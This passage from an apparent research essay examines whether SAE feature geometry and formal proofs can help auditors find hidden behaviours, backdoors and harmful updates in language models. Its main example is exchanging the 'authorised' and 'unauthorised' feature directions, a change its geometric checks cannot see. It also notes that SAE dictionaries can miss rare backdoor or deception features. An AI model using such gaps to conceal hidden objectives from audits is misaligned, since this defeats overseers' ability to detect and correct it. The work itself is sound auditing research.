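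Tools that inspect the model's internals did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by about four percentage points on the models trained hardest to conceal their behaviour. A tool that listed active SAE features provided little benefit on any type of model, though it did help with one model that was biased against regulating AI. The agent noticed this bias in one run of 16 without the tool and in eight with it, because the agent got ideas for questions from features about AI governance. With three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 runs. The SAE tool helped by showing what the features respond to, which their geometry doesn't reveal.

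### How many features can be read at once

An auditor who knows the feature directions may want a detector that reports which features are active. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact geometric test for how many features can be active at once before such a detector may fail. They assume that each feature is either absent or active at strength 1. They also assume the toy autoencoder's detector, which takes the inner product of the activation with each feature direction, adds a fixed bias and reports the feature if the result is positive.

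Consider one feature with a direction of length 1, and suppose at most k features are active. If the feature is absent, its reading is highest when the active features are the k with the largest positive overlaps with it. If it is present, its reading is lowest when its k − 1 companions are those with the most negative overlaps. Some bias separates the two cases exactly when

(sum of the k largest positive overlaps) + (sum of the k − 1 largest negative overlaps, ignoring signs) < 1.

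If there are too few overlaps of one sign, we add up those there are. When the inequality holds for every feature, the detector reads every combination of up to k features correctly. When it fails for some feature, the detector gets some combination wrong, whatever the biases. Applied to arrangements from earlier sections, the test gives:

| Arrangement | Largest sum, k = 1 | Largest sum, k = 2 | Guaranteed |
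|---|---|---|---|
| tetrahedron | 0 | 0.333 | 3 |
| triangle | 0 | 0.500 | 2 |
| opposed pair | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |
| pentagon | 0.309 | 1.427 | 1 |
| cube | 0.333 | 1.667 | 1 |
| tight antiprism | 0.333 | 1.471 | 1 |
| vectors at 0°, 10°, 100°, 120° and 240° | 0.985 | 1.706 | 1 |
| doubled tetrahedron | 1.000 | 1.333 | 0 |

The test doesn't require symmetry, so the five irregular vectors get the same guarantee as the pentagon even though they belong to no association scheme. But they have much less slack, so their guarantee tolerates less measurement error. If every overlap is off by at most δ, the sum changes by at most (2k − 1)δ. For a single feature, the guarantee therefore holds for errors of up to 0.69 with the pentagon but only 0.015 with the irregular vectors, while an exact scheme label tolerates no error.

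Symmetry is useful because it gives a closed formula for the number of active features the detector is guaranteed to recover. In an equiangular tight frame (ETF) of 50 vectors in 25 dimensions, every overlap is 1/7 or −1/7. For k = 3 the sum is 3/7 + 2/7 = 5/7, so the detector always recovers three active features, even if every overlap is off by up to 0.057. For k = 4 the sum is 4/7 + 3/7 = 1, and the guarantee fails. The readout for an absent feature is 4/7 when four features with positive overlaps are active, and the readout for a present feature is also 1 − 3/7 = 4/7 when three others with negative overlaps are active, so no bias can separate the two cases. For any real ETF larger than a simplex, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that the guaranteed number is ⌊⌈1/μ⌉/2⌋, where μ is the absolute value of each overlap.

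Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that the same ETF can still recover a larger set, with an example of six active features and a threshold of 6/7. Six active features can raise an absent feature's reading to 6/7 at most, so this threshold gives no false reports. An active feature exceeds 6/7 only if at least three of its five overlaps with the other active features are positive. In the version of the frame they used, the vectors sum to zero, so each has 21 positive and 28 negative overlaps. If the signs were independent, only about 2% of sets of six would meet this condition for every active feature. When only two features are active and their overlap is negative, the same threshold misses both. The example with six features therefore doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that holds for three.

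### Worst cases and typical cases

The guaranteed number grows at most in proportion to √d, where d is the number of dimensions. If features are active at random instead, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that a nearly tight frame with small overlaps recovers a number of order d/log n with high probability, where n is the number of features. For a tight frame of unit vectors, their condition on the average number of active features k is

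k ≤ d · (1/(8 ln(2n/ε)) − μ/6),

where ε is the allowed chance of any error and μ is the largest overlap.

The constants matter at realistic sizes. An ETF of 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions would guarantee 33 active features in the worst case, although the arithmetic conditions rule out such a frame. With ε = 1%, the formula for random activity allows only about 21. If the same number of directions are chosen at random, the largest overlap is just under 0.10. That guarantees five active features in the worst case, because no nine overlaps can add up to 1, but it makes the right-hand side of the formula negative, so the formula guarantees nothing. The formula is conservative, and treating the interference as normally distributed noise suggests that these random directions would usually work with about 40 active features. An auditor who needs a proof could rely on only five, or run the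 exact test on the full Gram matrix to look for a higher number.

We can also allow detectors that use any linear threshold instead of the feature directions themselves. Borobia and colleagues show that when no such detector works for some feature, a short certificate proves it. The certificate lists at most d + 2 combinations of features, some containing the feature and some not, with weights that give both groups the same average activation. A linear threshold that separated the groups would also separate their averages, so no such threshold exists. Anyone who has the directions can check the certificate without trusting the software that found it. Borobia and colleagues also point out that an active feature needs some minimum strength, because a feature that can be arbitrarily weak is never separable from an absent one.

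All these results assume that the directions are correct and that an activation is exactly the sum of its active features. Even then, they certify only the detector, because the model may use the features in some other way or not at all.

### Proofs of accuracy

Proving something about a network's behaviour requires analysing the whole network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for 151 one-layer transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, few enough to prove the accuracy by trying them all. They aimed to prove a good lower bound with less computation by using an explanation of how the network works. The networks' attention to a number is about 3.4 times their attention to the number one below it, and they copy whatever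 they attend to. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues assumed the worst possible effect for every part that the explanation leaves out.

| What the proof uses | Operations, roughly | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| the network's division into three separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| the attention and copying pattern as well | 2 million | 70.2% |

The proofs became shorter as they used more of the explanation, but the bounds became weaker because the explanation is only approximately true. Gross and colleagues say the main obstacle to proving bounds for larger networks is that small errors accumulate. The attention scores come from a product of several matrices that is close to a very simple matrix. But when they simplified the matrices one by one and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the bound became trivial. They suspect that there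 is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

Wu and colleagues used regular shapes to shorten such proofs. They studied 100 networks trained on the group S₅, the 120 rearrangements of five objects. In their account, each neuron has two associated vectors from a finite set that the group's representation permutes. For the four-dimensional standard representation, the smallest such set is a regular simplex with five corners. In networks trained on two other groups, they found a tetrahedron and an icosahedron.

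The checking program takes a label for each neuron, made up of a representation and a set of vectors. It builds an idealised network that follows the labels exactly, which it can check with a single input pair because of the symmetry. It then bounds how far the real network's outputs can differ from the ideal ones. A wrong label can weaken this bound but can never make it false. This would be valuable in an audit, because the auditor could use labels supplied by the developer without having to trust that they are correct.

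The program proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, and took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. For roughly half the networks it proved nothing, although trying every input gave an average accuracy of 100%. Many of these networks deviated from the explanation, for instance by leaving out some of the pairs of vectors. A failed proof is therefore evidence of a gap in the explanation rather than of bad behaviour. A similar program based on the coset account always gave a bound of zero, though Wu and colleagues note that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary.

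The method isn't limited to symmetric networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it as a way to assess any causal explanation of a network, however it was produced. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) used the signs of the weights in some small networks, without using angles, to recover the logical formulas those networks compute.

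Researchers have obtained guarantees for larger networks by proving narrower claims. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies automated verifiers to vision models and certifies that a circuit, a selected part of the network, agrees with the whole model throughout a continuous region of inputs. This shows that the circuit describes the model faithfully in that region, but not that the model behaves acceptably. Nobody seems to have published a comparable proof for a released language model. Scale is one obstacle. Another is that an accuracy proof needs the right answer for every input, and "has no hidden objective" can't be specified as a list of right answers.

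### Exchanging two features

Even a perfectly measured shape doesn't show how later layers use the features, which an auditor needs to know. Suppose a network represents "the user is authorised" and "the user is not authorised" as opposite directions on an axis of their own, and a later layer runs a command when the activation points towards "authorised". If we swap the two directions but leave the later layer unchanged, the network runs commands for unauthorised users and refuses authorised ones. The Gram matrix stays the same, even with the features labelled, because the two features still have overlap −1 with each other and 0 with every other feature. Its eigenvalues, design strength, association scheme, strata and recovery guarantee therefore stay the same too.

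The exchange applies a reflection to the feature directions, which preserves their Gram matrix, but it does not reflect the weights that read those directions.

The more symmetric a shape is, the more ways its features can be exchanged without changing the Gram matrix that the label specifies. Of the 120 ways to reassign five features to the corners of a pentagon, ten leave the matrix unchanged. In a simplex with ten corners, all 3,628,800 reassignments do. In the frame with vectors at 0°, 10°, 100°, 120° and 240°, any exchange changes the matrix. Symmetry makes a label shorter but less informative about which feature is where, which can be the most important question in an audit.

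An auditor can supply the missing information by finding out which inputs activate each direction and what happens when the direction changes. Levine warns that a direction that predicts a feature may only be correlated with it. To show that the network uses the direction, the auditor has to overwrite part of the activation with its value on a different input and see whether the behaviour changes. The auditor needs these experiments even when the shape and its labels are known, because networks that added numbers by the clock and pizza algorithms had equally good circles but failed differently under intervention.

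### What a dictionary leaves out

In a released model, the directions usually come from an SAE and depend on how researchers fitted it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, fitted SAEs to the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. In SAEs with about 131,000 directions for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across starts. They found similar instability in several layers of three models. They conclude that an SAE's directions are a useful way to decompose activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

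*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the features that reappear in independently fitted SAEs carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The other features have little effect individually and tend to lie in subspaces that do reappear, though their directions within those subspaces vary between fits. An audit could therefore rely more on a subspace than on the angles between SAE directions inside it, because a shape label for those directions could describe one SAE training run rather than the model.

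The unstable features may still matter for safety. Gerasimov and colleagues report that these features mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. A backdoor, which is a harmful behaviour that only a particular phrase triggers, could produce such a feature.

A dictionary can also miss a feature altogether. Classical theorems guarantee that the true directions can be recovered when features are exactly sparse and occur in sufficiently varied combinations, but Levine notes that real activations violate these conditions because features occur together. An SAE may merge two features that occur together into one direction. It can also reconstruct activations well while omitting a rare feature, because a feature that is active at a typical strength on one token in ten million accounts for only about a ten-millionth of the variance. Such a feature has a 37% chance of never appearing in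 a random sample of ten million tokens. An auditor who finds no direction for deception in a dictionary therefore can't conclude that the model has none.

### Detecting changes between versions

The best case for using geometry in audits is that it could help an auditor decide which features to examine. If a group of features had a stable shape in one version of a model and a different shape in the next, the auditor could investigate that group, even if neither shape had a meaning.

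Some evidence suggests that this kind of alarm could work. Minder and co-workers, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, gave an AI agent the differences between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning data significantly more accurately than methods limited to prompting the model. But these models had been fine-tuned on narrow subjects, which changes a small and recognisable part of the representation. Worrying behaviour that emerges gradually over a long training run may be harder to detect. The agent also compared activations directly, so its success is only weak evidence that a Gram matrix would be enough.

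An auditor with access to a model's weights does not need a geometric alarm to find out whether the model has changed at all, because comparing the two files is enough. When one version is a fine-tuned copy of the other, both normally use nearly the same coordinates, so the auditor can also compare each direction with its counterpart in the other version. That comparison would reveal the exchange of the authorised and unauthorised directions, which the Gram matrix does not show. Gram matrices are more useful for comparing separately trained models, whose coordinates have no common meaning.

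The alarm also shouldn't go off when a change is harmless, and random directions are the wrong baseline for testing this. The interference ratio that Borobia and colleagues measured is nearly the same for all random sets, but it differs by 0.0075 between two dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer of Pythia-160m. An alarm calibrated on random directions would therefore go off when someone refitted the SAE. The right baseline is how much the result varies when the whole measurement is repeated on harmless versions of the same model. There seems to be no published false-alarm rate for a test of this kind.

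The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on how rare harmful updates are. Suppose one update in 1,000 introduces a hidden behaviour and the alarm catches 80% of these. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, about 98% of alarms would be false. For half of the alarms to be real, the rate would have to be about 0.08%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would require roughly 3,700 independent harmless updates without a single alarm. A higher rate may be acceptable if an alarm only leads to a closer inspection, since at 5% a developer who makes 50 updates a year would face two or three unnecessary inspections. But if the alarm monitors 1,000 shapes and goes off when any of them changes, each shape can have a false-alarm rate of only about 0.005% to keep the total at 5%.

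Researchers could begin to measure these rates now. AuditBench provides 56 models with known hidden behaviours, and researchers could easily make harmless controls by fine-tuning the same base model in the same way on ordinary conversations. They could then set the alarm's threshold using some of the controls, count false alarms on the rest, and count how many of the 56 models trigger the alarm. They should also test a direct comparison of activations in the same way, because a change in shape is worth monitoring only if it reveals something the simpler comparison misses.
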